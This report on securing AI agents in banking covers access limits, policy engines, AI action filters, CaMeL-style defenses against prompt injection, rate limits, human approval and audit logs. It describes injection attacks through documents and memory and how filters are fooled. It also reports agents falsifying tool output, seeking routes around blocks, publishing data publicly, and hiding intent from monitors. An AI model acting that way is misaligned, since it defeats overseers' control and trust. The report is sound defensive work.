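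If the agent runs on the employee's account, its effective permissions are U alone, including any rights the employee still has from earlier jobs. The agent can open all 300 folders, regardless of the limits set for the agent or the task.

Many firms connect software through service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. If five agents share one account, it needs every permission that any of the five needs, so each agent also gets the permissions of the other four. The firm can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others. The systems the agents use can identify only the shared account, so they can't check what the employee behind a request is allowed to do.

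The cyber agencies describe what can happen when nobody checks the user's rights. A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the IT group that is allowed to touch those logs, but the agent has write access and deletes them.

An agent can hand parts of its job to sub-agents, and this can break the rule in two ways. If the agent passes on a copy of its own credential, a sub-agent that only has to translate one letter can open every folder the agent can. If the sub-agent has a wider credential of its own, the agent can use the sub-agent to do things it couldn't do directly. Under the overlap rule, permissions stay the same or shrink at each hand-off, so a sub-agent that summarises one of the 35 folders can open only that folder.

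The agencies advise firms to prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and to require that delegated access has an expiry time and a record of each grant in the chain. JPMorgan Chase similarly wants firms to keep records that let them reconstruct who authorised a material action, what the authorisation covered, and how that authority changed along the way.

Some of the tools for limiting an agent's access already exist. OAuth, the standard that lets one application use a person's account at another without the password, issues tokens with limited permissions. An extension called token exchange lets a token name both the person and the software acting for them. Each system that receives the token still has to check both names and work out what both are allowed to do, and older systems may recognise only one.

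Booth and colleagues list OAuth among the standards that NIST is considering, and ask how firms should handle work that an agent does "on behalf of" a person. Their paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a notice for a conference talk. NIST intends the project to lead to practical guidelines, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the centre's term for AI.

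### Access that changes with context

Traditional access systems mostly apply fixed rules about which identities may open which records. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board recommends "dynamic" identity and access management for agents, which grants, changes or withdraws permissions in real time according to context. Its definition of context includes the user's behaviour and location and the security of their device, factors that suit people better than agents. For an agent, more useful context would be the current task, what the agent has already read and whether anyone has changed its tools since the bank approved them.

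With such a system, the bank could give the filing agent access to a customer's folder when a document arrives and remove that access once the agent has filed the document. It could also stop an agent from emailing outsiders for the rest of a run once it has read text from an outsider. The agent would then never meet all three conditions for data theft in the same run, but could still send email during runs that involve only internal text.

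This works only if the system decides whether to allow access each time the agent makes a request. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation grants a customer-support agent broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on that first decision. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling component can then use sensitive account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

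The Board's definition also includes using AI to verify access continuously. A model that judges whether a request looks normal can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it. The bank can limit this danger by letting the model withdraw access but never grant more than the fixed rules allow. Checking every request also makes the agents depend on the checking service. If that service fails, the bank must either stop its agents or let their requests through unchecked, and it should stop any agent with access to customer data.

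### Dividing the work between agents

Separation of duties can also limit what any one agent reaches. The cyber agencies suggest separate roles that they call orchestrator, reader and actuator.

For the filing job, the reader would open the uploaded document, with access to nothing else, and return one of the 12 document types and a date. The actuator would put the file in the right folder without reading it, and the orchestrator would pass the job between them. If a document contained hidden instructions, they would reach only the reader, which could at worst return a wrong type or date.

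The protection depends on restricting what the reader can return. If it could write a free-text summary, the summary might carry the hidden instructions to the next agent. Because the agents may collude, the bank also has to consider their joint reach, which is everything that any of them can do. If none of the three can send email, they can't email a customer's file to a stranger even if they collude. The actuator's job is simple enough for an ordinary script, which would leave the bank with one fewer agent to secure.

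### The filing agent with a narrower account

Suppose the bank leaves the original filing agent's work undivided but gives the agent a new account. With this account, the agent can open only the records of customers whose documents arrive that day, up to 2,000 of them, and it can't send email. The table uses the earlier assumptions of $20 per leaked record and a 0.5% yearly chance of a leak.

| | Original account | Restricted account |
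|---|---:|---:|
| Customers whose records it can read | 1.2 million | 2,000 a day |
| Can send email | Yes | No |
| Worst leak in one day | $24 million | $40,000 |
| Expected loss from leaks per year | $120,000 | $200 |
| Documents left for clerks | None | 60 a day |
| Yearly cost of the restriction | None | $42,500 |

The worst case falls by a factor of 600. Removing email should also make a leak less likely, but the table doesn't count this.

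The $40,000 is the worst case for a single day. The agent gets a new list every morning, so a leak that went unnoticed for 20 working days could cost up to $800,000. The agent would need 600 working days, or 2.4 years, to reach all 1.2 million customers, even if no customer appeared on the list twice. The limit also holds only if the agent keeps no notes or copies from earlier days.

A program that the agent can't influence has to produce the list of customers whose records the agent may open. If the agent could request records for any name it read in a document, anyone could make it open another customer's records by writing that customer's name in a document. The bank's upload page already identifies the customer who has logged in, so it can supply the names.

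Some documents, such as letters without a customer number, don't come through the upload page. Suppose these make up 3% of the total, or 60 a day, and a clerk needs three minutes to file each. At $30 an hour, this costs $22,500 a year. If maintaining the lists and permissions costs another $20,000, the restriction uses up $42,500 of the $250,000 that the agent saves.

In return, the expected loss falls by almost $120,000 a year. The restriction saves more than it costs if the yearly chance of a leak under the original account is above about 0.18%. Below that, a bank might still want the restriction to rule out losing $24 million at once.

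The bank could go further and give the agent access to one customer's folder at a time. If each document also started a fresh run, the mortgage applicant who hid instructions in white text could reach only their own records, because no other folder would be open while the agent read the document. Most documents would then put $20 at risk. Documents that concern several people, such as a joint mortgage with a guarantor, would need an exception.

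### How often agents have too much access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations often grant permissions too broadly. They give no figures, but their examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

In 2011 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley examined 940 Android applications and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't need, often because the documentation had confused the developers. In 2023 Microsoft reported that people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held in cloud systems. Microsoft sold software for managing permissions, so it had a reason to publicise a low figure, and some unused permissions are kept for emergencies. Neither study covers AI agents, but firms give agents permissions through much the same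 cloud systems, often in a hurry, so agents' permissions are unlikely to match their needs much more closely.

JPMorgan Chase, which does not sell access tools, told the Financial Stability Board that many practices for governing agents "remain nascent and are not yet uniformly implemented". This statement covers more than access, but it suggests that few firms have completed all the steps above. A bank could check its own progress by comparing the permissions each agent holds with those the agent has used in the past 90 days.

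OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws, includes "Identity and Privilege Abuse" in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The Financial Stability Board's draft and the cyber agencies both refer firms to this list. It also promotes "least agency", meaning that a firm should give an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. The list reflects the judgement of security practitioners, so it can't establish how common such abuse is.

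The cyber agencies go further than least privilege and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A bank that followed this literally could not use the filing agent even with the narrower account, because customers' documents are sensitive. It would also have to give up agents that look for fraud, and would lose more money to criminals. JPMorgan Chase argues instead for controls proportionate to each agent's risk. That seems the better approach for an agent whose access the bank can narrow and measure. The agencies' advice makes more sense when nobody has yet mapped what the agent can access.

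### Where limits on access fall short

Some agents need wide access, such as those that look for new patterns of fraud. The bank can still stop such an agent from changing or sending anything, and it can replace names and account numbers with codes. It should treat the coded data as sensitive, because a few purchases can be enough to single out a customer. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people and found that the place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them.

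Some old core banking systems make access hard to limit because they offer only a few broad roles, such as reading every customer's record or none. The bank can put a program in front of such a system that holds the broad credential and passes on only permitted requests. This program then becomes a target, because anyone who takes it over gets full access. Alternatively, the bank can copy the day's 2,000 records to a separate store each morning, but then it must protect a second copy of sensitive data and keep it up to date.

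Even a modern system may not enforce its own rules on software that uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. An assistant working for one customer should not have been able to change another customer's place. The booking system probably relied on its web pages to hide such actions, and accepted them when they were requested another way.

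Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose an agent can update customers' phone numbers and have the bank's systems text a customer a login code. An outsider who manipulated the agent into doing both could take over an account. Permissions can also combine across programs. If another program reads customers' folders and acts on any change-of-address form it finds, the filing agent could change a customer's address by adding a form to the folder.

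Information can combine in the same way. An executive's calendar and a list of visitors to the building may each be open to hundreds of staff, but an agent that reads both could work out that the bank is about to buy a competitor. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined.

In *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), the Dubai Financial Services Authority asks whether firms control the intended outcomes of an agent's work as well as its permitted actions. An access system controls only the actions. Reviewers can look for dangerous combinations of permissions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent with five permissions has ten possible pairs and ten sets of three, and a team can discuss ten pairs in an afternoon, but an agent with 30 permissions has 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

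## Automatic checks on each action

An agent that handles refunds needs permission to make them, and that permission also lets it make fraudulent ones. To detect these, the bank can check each tool call against rules about amounts, recipients and the origin of the data before the call takes effect.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that the bank has charged them twice, and the agent proposes a refund of $180. Its tool call specifies the refund tool, the original payment, the amount and the receiving account. The program around the model sends this call to a policy engine, an ordinary program that checks the call against the bank's rules. The agent cannot change or bypass the policy engine. The EFR recommends checking amounts and recipients this way, and advises firms not to rely on the model's reasoning alone.

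The engine receives the proposed action, its arguments, the agent's identity and a record of where each argument came from. Here the amount came from the bank's ledger and the account number from the customer's email. The engine looks up the original payment itself, because the agent's description of it may be wrong. It then allows the action, blocks it, modifies it or escalates it to a person. It might, for example, replace the emailed account number with that of the account that made the original payment.

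If the engine modifies a call, it should report the change to the agent. Otherwise, if the engine cuts a refund from $180 to $100, the agent might still tell the customer to expect $180.

Three rules for a bank might look like this:

```
RULE refund
  if account is not the one that made the payment:     block
  if amount is more than the original payment:         block
  if amount > $200:                                    escalate
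  if today's refunds + amount > $20,000:               escalate
  otherwise:                                           allow

RULE email to a customer
  if address is not on file for this customer:         block
  if an attachment belongs to another customer:        block
  if the text contains a full card number:             mask it, then send
  otherwise:                                           allow

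RULE payment to a supplier
  if account is not registered for this supplier:      block
  if amount came from an outside document
     and does not match the purchase order:            escalate
  otherwise:                                           allow
```

The supplier rule would stop the payment in the earlier example of poisoned memory, where a forged letter led an agent to note a false change of bank details. The false account number would still be in the agent's notes, but it would not match the register. The rule works only if the agent can't edit the register.

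A blocked agent may look for another way to do the same thing, so the bank should also count how often the checks block it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent that returns to asking a person for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Fixed rules and AI filters

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same input. The bank can test it with refunds of $200.00 and $200.01, an auditor can read it, and no wording in an email can change its answer. But it catches only the cases someone has written into it.

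Rules that check only the type of action miss attacks that use the same type of action as the real task. For example, if an employee asks an agent to change a scheduled payment, a rule that permits such changes will also permit an attacker's change. *Bounded Agents* (2026) attributes 14 (78%) of the cases its rules missed to this overlap.

A rule can also allow far more than its author realises. Anthropic and OpenAI both found that many users let their coding agents run any command beginning with "python", which starts programs written in that language. Such a program can delete files or send data, so this rule permits almost anything.

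The alternative to fixed rules is a second AI model that reads the proposed action and its context and decides whether to allow it. This filter can catch actions that nobody listed in advance. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the company's filter blocked the attempt. A fixed rule would have blocked it only if someone had thought to restrict that site.

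AI filters sometimes make mistakes. Anthropic's filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study of 1,053 coding sessions. In a separate test, it missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, down from 12% before Anthropic improved it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filter stopped 90.3% of simulated cases in which an agent overreached and 99.3% of simulated prompt injections. The filter also approved 99.1% of real requests that went beyond the agent's isolated environment.

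Both companies tested their own products. Anthropic also commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with the filter on. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, so by the earlier 3/n rule, attacks could still succeed in about 4% of new scenarios.

Suppose a bank's agents propose 10,000 sensitive actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A filter that caught 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly stopped 0.9% of the others would block 9 harmful actions, miss 1 and stop about 90 legitimate ones. About 10 out of every 11 blocks would be false alarms, and employees reviewing the blocks might soon expect every alarm to be false.

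Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a filter with a 99% success rate is useless for security, because an attacker will search for the 1% it misses. The argument is strong for attackers, who can try repeatedly, but weaker for mistakes, which don't adapt to the filter. A filter that catches 90% of mistakes therefore prevents most of the harm they would cause.

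Filters are less dependable when a model commits a breach knowingly. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent could write a request that looks harmless, or cause harm inside the isolated environment, where their filter doesn't check actions. They don't expect such filters ever to provide firm guarantees.

A bank can combine the two methods by running the fixed rules first and letting the filter add restrictions but not remove them, as with AI checks on access. Anthropic's tool also applies fixed rules first, and it ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Its filter should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, but this ban can fail because a model classifies the actions.

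### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Rules about the origin of data work only if the system tracks it. In an ordinary agent, one model reads everything, so any account number it writes may depend on any text it has read. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, solves this by dividing the work between two models and tracking every value that passes between them.

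The privileged model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but never the contents of a document or email. It writes a program for the whole task in a restricted version of Python. The quarantined model reads the untrusted contents and returns values such as a date or an amount, but it has no tools. Willison had proposed this division in 2023.

If an employee asks the agent to pay a printer's invoice, the privileged model might write:

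```
invoice = read_file("printer_invoice.pdf")
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", invoice)
send_payment(account, amount)
```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. The program has no step that sends email, and the instruction can't add one because the model that wrote the program was never given the invoice. But a hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this weakness in Willison's original proposal.

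CaMeL addresses it with an interpreter, a program that runs the privileged model's code line by line. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and any value computed from others inherits their labels. Both the account number and the amount therefore carry the invoice's label. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to a rule, which allows or denies the call.

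*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample rule that forbids a payment if its recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. This rule would stop the attacker, but also every payment based on an invoice. A bank could instead have the program take the account number from the bank's supplier register and compare the amount with the purchase order.

According to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL's basic guarantee is that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new branch. The rules on labels extend this protection to the data in each call.

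This guarantee doesn't depend on a model detecting an attack, so a more persuasive injection is no more likely to break it. The guarantee covers only manipulation through untrusted data, however. If the privileged model misinterprets the employee's request, or the quarantined model misreads $1,800 as $18,000, CaMeL stops the payment only if it breaks one of the bank's rules.

### What the protection costs

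Debenedetti and colleagues reported in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the test set described earlier, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Later tests found a larger drop in tasks completed. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with its data rules on and off. They also tested Randori, their own design. The table shows the share of tasks completed when no attack was under way.

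| Design | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| CaMeL, data rules off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, data rules on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, data rules on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

Each figure could be off by 20 points or more because there were so few tasks, but CaMeL's rate fell sharply with both models. With its rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Many of the tasks require actions the rules forbid, such as paying a bill from a file. A bank could send these cases to a person, so the 37.5% is closer to the share of tasks the agent could finish alone than to the share the bank could complete.

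Agents that plan without seeing the data also complete fewer tasks, even when there are no data rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on multi-step professional tasks and found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve.

Some of CaMeL's success against attacks may come from leaving tasks unfinished, since an agent that stops early gives an attacker little to exploit. In an adapted test, *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival system that the paper proposes completed 59. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that with one model, CaMeL usually retrieved the necessary data but stopped before finishing the user's task.

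The protection also has gaps. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the data rules off, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose any action without changing the plan.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks data. For example, when a program changes a value only if a customer's balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. The interpreter labels the value as secret only if it changes, so an unchanged value can leave the bank without triggering a rule. To exploit this, an attacker would need the privileged model to write such a program, which is difficult because that model never reads the attacker's text.

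### Newer designs

CaMeL checks each call as the program reaches it, so it may reach a forbidden step only after completing several others. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before anything runs. It converts the program into a map of every order in which the steps could occur, and a standard verification tool searches this map for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the privileged model receives that path and can use it to write a better plan. A bank could use this to require a sanctions check before any payment abroad. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans, because it simplifies loops to keep the map finite.

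CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents pass work to one another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, each agent ran CaMeL correctly, but a database of job applicants contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent put a summary of the data into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. However, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test provides little evidence of how strong models would fare against better attacks.

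Other designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the agent that reads untrusted data keep its tools, but restricts which ones it may use afterwards. Another design, Randori, first practises on artificial data, where errors do no harm, and its plan can approve specific uses of untrusted data before the agent sees any. Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the task was to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data comes from can't distinguish the genuine contents from the false ones, because both come from the same place and the user asked for a payment.

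Banks also have old systems that an agent can operate only through the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to such agents, but an attack that altered the screen image got past even its strongest check.

### Limits on value, rate and recipients

A bank can limit its losses without knowing whether each action is right. Under the sample refund rule, a person must approve any refund that is above $200 or would take the day's total past $20,000. Unless that person approves more, an attacker with full control of the agent could take at most $20,000 in a day. The attacker would also have to be a customer with payments to refund, because refunds go only to the account that made the payment.

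An agent could get around the limit on each refund by splitting a refund of $1,000 into five of $200. The bank therefore also needs limits on the total per customer and per day, and these must cover all its agents together. Otherwise ten agents with a limit of $20,000 each could pay out $200,000. The engine should count a payment towards the total before sending it, or two simultaneous requests could each appear to fit under the limit but together exceed it.

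Agents sometimes repeat a request because the first answer was slow. The EFR recommends idempotency keys, which are unique numbers that let the payment system recognise a repeated request and pay only once.

Rate limits also work for actions that don't involve money. One of Anthropic's agents tried to shut down programs in about 2,000 places at once, and the company's AI filter stopped it. A fixed limit of 20 shutdowns an hour would have blocked almost all of the shutdowns without anyone having to judge the agent's purpose. Limits have to allow for busy days, though. If a technical fault charged 5,000 customers twice, the refund agent would reach its limit by mid-morning, and a person would have to raise it.

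If an agent can lose at most r dollars a minute and stopping it takes t minutes, the most it can lose is r × t. A fixed limit on r works even when nobody is watching, though firms often focus on reducing t through better monitoring.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock trading has needed such limits for years, because ordinary trading software can lose money faster than people can react. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

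Knight had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that, on the eighth server, switched on an old function Knight no longer used. That function kept sending orders without registering that other traders had already filled earlier ones. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Because software can act within seconds, a limit needs to block its actions automatically, not just appear on a report.

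The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, before the loss. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them to the exchange. These checks must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be errors because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must keep direct control of the checks. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under this rule.

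Knight's software was not AI, but the same checks would work on an agent's orders because they depend on the order, not on how the software produced it.

### When the harm lies in the meaning

Share orders are unusually easy to check. Each one names a stock, a quantity and usually a price, so a program can calculate the money at risk and add it to the firm's other positions. But a trader can still manipulate the market with orders that each stay within the risk limits, for instance by placing large orders and cancelling them before they execute.

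Office work rarely provides such numbers. Suppose an agent emails a borrower, "You can skip your next payment." The address is correct, the email has no attachment, and the agent has sent only three messages that day. The email would pass every check in the sample rule. But if nobody at the bank has agreed to this, the borrower may miss a payment and damage their credit record.

Fixed rules are also least effective at catching the kinds of information that agents leak most. A program can recognise a card number by its pattern, but it can't easily recognise a sentence that reveals a customer's illness or personal preferences. In tests by Guo and colleagues, agents leaked personal preferences far more often than card details.

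A bank can make some office work more like a share order. The agent could choose one of 30 approved letters and fill in the name, date and amount from the bank's database, instead of writing freely. A fixed rule can then check each field. The bank loses some of the language model's flexibility, but most letters about missing accounts or late payments don't need it. For the remaining letters, the bank can use an AI filter and accept some errors, or have a person read those that could commit the bank to something.

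## Human approval, monitoring and shutdown

When a bank can't check automatically whether an action is right, it can have a person decide. But people read far more slowly than agents work, so the bank has to choose which actions people review. It also has to monitor the other actions for harm and stop the agent quickly if it finds any.

### Forms of human oversight

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board lists six common forms of oversight.

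| Form | What people do | Example or use in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer is frustrated |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors performance | Firms with many uses of AI |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | AI agents |
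| Kill switch | Halt the AI or reduce what it may do | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Reconsider a result when a customer appeals | Loan denials |

A bank will usually combine several of these controls. If an agent issues refunds, staff might approve the large ones, respond to alerts about the rest and keep a kill switch ready. Contestability helps only customers who know that something has gone wrong. A customer can appeal against a refused loan, but is unlikely to find out that an agent has copied their records.

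According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, a draft from the Board favours human-in-command oversight because people can't review every decision as the number of agents grows. The Board still advises firms to require human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope.

The final October version adds risk-based approval triggers. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) describes these as specific conditions that make human approval necessary. An agent can then take most steps alone and stop for approval at a few.

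### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose the filing agent takes 50 steps on each of its 2,000 daily documents. If a person spent 10 seconds approving each step, the approvals would take 278 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 35 people. At $30 an hour, this work would cost almost $2.1 million a year, compared with the $250,000 the agent saves.

If the bank instead has a person check 5% of the documents for two minutes each, the work takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day and costs $25,000 a year. How many errors this catches depends on which documents the person checks. The agent misfiles 20 documents a day, and a random 5% sample would contain only one of them on average.

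If triggers send a share f of the errors to a reviewer, who spots a share d of those, the review catches f × d of all errors. With f = 75% and d = 80%, it catches 60%, or 12 misfiled documents a day. If people approved every step, f would be 100%, but a reviewer with ten seconds and little context might spot only 30% of the errors. The review would then catch half as many errors and cost the bank over 80 times as much.

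Even the cheaper review may not be worth its cost. The reviewer costs $100 a day, but catching 12 misfiled documents a day saves only $60, because each costs $5 to correct. The review pays for itself only if it also catches rarer, more expensive errors, such as sending a document to the wrong customer. In the earlier example, 50 such errors a year at $500 each cost another $100 a day. Catching 60% of them would raise the total saving to $120 a day. A bank should therefore choose review triggers that catch costly errors, even if they miss many cheap ones.

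### Writing approval triggers

JPMorgan Chase suggests that firms decide when an agent must stop by considering an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders. For an agent that prepares payments and writes to customers, a bank might write these triggers:

| Trigger | Condition | Harm it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A payment above $10,000, or more than $10,000 to one recipient in a week | A large error, or a large payment split into small ones |
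| Irreversible step | Deleting a file that has no backup, sending a document outside the bank, or releasing a fraud hold | Damage that staff would discover too late to undo |
| New recipient | An account the bank has never paid, or one whose details changed in the past 30 days | A forged change of bank details |
| Data outside the task | Opening the record of a customer the task does not concern | A misread name, a hidden instruction or a forbidden shortcut |

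A fraud hold blocks a suspicious payment until someone reviews it. If an agent releases the hold, the money may be gone within seconds. Greenberg Traurig lists systems that release such holds among the uses that may get closer attention from US bank examiners.

The policy engine, the program that checks each tool call, should decide whether a trigger applies. If the bank relies on the agent to ask for approval, the trigger will fail when the agent has misread the situation or is knowingly breaking a rule. The engine should also tie each approval to one exact action, so the agent can't get approval to send $12,000 and then send $120,000. If nobody answers in time, the engine should block the action.

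Before switching the triggers on, the bank can run them on last month's records and count how often each would have applied. If payments to new recipients would produce 400 approval requests a day and large payments only 30, reviewers will spend nearly all their time on new recipients. The bank could then require approval only for payments over $500 to new recipients, and accept some small losses.

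An agent may also learn to keep payments just below the threshold, much as it could split a refund. Banks already check cash deposits for this pattern, because money launderers keep deposits just below the amount banks must report. Banks can check an agent's payments in the same way.

### Two people for a payment

The Financial Stability Board suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation for agents' financial transactions above a certain value. It also suggests denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment.

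With dual authorisation, the agent can prepare the payment, but two people have to approve it. One compares it with the invoice and the supplier register, and the other releases it. The payment system checks that the approvals came from two different people, and the agent has no access to either person's credentials. The approvers should use separate devices that no shared tool controls, because the Binance thieves used one internal tool to take over two engineers' devices.

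If two people check each payment and each independently misses 30% of the bad ones, both will miss only 9%. But if the second person just trusts the first, the pair will still miss 30%. They will also miss the same payments if the same screen misleads them both.

Citibank made such an error in August 2020, without an AI agent. It meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million of its own money. One contractor entered the payment, another checked it and a Citibank manager approved it. To keep the loan principal inside the bank, they had to override three settings in the software. They overrode only one, and all three believed this was enough.

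The software warned them that money would leave the bank, but it did not show how much. They were expecting an interest payment to go out, so the warning gave them no reason to stop. An approval screen for an agent's payment should therefore show the full amount and the recipient. The bank's own systems should supply these details, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake.

### Reviewers who approve without looking

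The Board's example of human-in-the-loop oversight is approving health insurance claims, where review can be careless. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had selected the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report. Spending two minutes on each of 300,000 claims would take 10,000 hours, compared with 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

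Users of coding agents also approve most requests for permission. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent accepted 93%. This is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

Reviewers who check an agent's work can still accept its mistakes. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Checking payments is a different task, but a payment reviewer also sees the agent's answer before forming an opinion.

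Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. As an agent improves and its errors become rarer, its reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

The Financial Stability Board advises firms to study how reviewers decide. If reviewers approve everything without changes, they may be rubber-stamping. If they constantly override the agent, its instructions or its model may be unsuitable. Firms can record how long each decision takes, whether the reviewer opened the underlying document, and what share of requests each reviewer approves.

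A reviewer who approves 99% of requests may be careless or may be reviewing an agent that makes few mistakes. The bank can find out which by mixing in requests that it knows are wrong and that are blocked from taking effect even if approved. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 such requests in a month, their true detection rate is probably between about 40% and 80%. This range is wide, but it would clearly distinguish them from a reviewer who catches two.

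The pattern may also show that a trigger is useless. If careful reviewers have approved all 400 requests from one trigger, then by the earlier 3/n rule, probably fewer than about 0.75% of such requests are bad. Removing or narrowing that trigger would give reviewers more time for requests from other triggers.

Reviewers also need an incentive to refuse approval when they should, and the Board suggests performance measures that reward the quality of decisions. An employee whose manager counts only completed approvals will learn to approve quickly. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), US examiners may consider whether the people overseeing an agent have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

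### What an audit trail has to hold

Most of the filing agent's 100,000 daily steps will run without human approval, so the bank needs a record of them. The Financial Stability Board suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including how the agent interpreted success. JPMorgan Chase adds who started, configured and approved the agent's work, what the agent read from memory, and why a system authorised each request.

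One entry might look like this:

```
Time:           3 December, 14:02:17
Task:           file document 88213 for customer 55190
Started by:     upload page
Agent:          filing agent, version 12
Request:        open the folder of customer 55109
Stated reason:  "the document names account 55109"
Authorisation:  granted, customer is on today's list
Result:         folder opened, 14 files listed
Approval:       none required
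```

The agent used a customer number with two digits swapped. An investigator who had only the request and the result would see an ordinary file access. Given the task and the stated reason, the agent most likely made a mistake, although a hidden instruction could have supplied the wrong number. The investigator can check for one by opening document 88213.

The version number should identify the exact model, instructions and tools, because a change to any of them can change what the agent does. The systems that receive the agent's requests should log the requests and results, because some agents falsified the recorded output of their own tool calls in the OpenAI test that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. The log should also identify customers' files without copying their contents, or it will become another store of sensitive data that someone could steal.

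### Signs of scope creep

Scope creep is the gradual expansion of what an agent does beyond its approved purpose. The draft gives two warning signs: an agent queries databases its task does not require, or it accesses customer records more broadly than necessary.

To detect this, the bank can compare the agent's access with the work it completes. The filing agent should open about one customer folder per document. If it opens 3,000 folders on a busy day and files 3,000 documents, the workload explains the increase. But someone should investigate if it files only 2,000 documents and opens 2,600 folders, to find out why it opened the extra 600.

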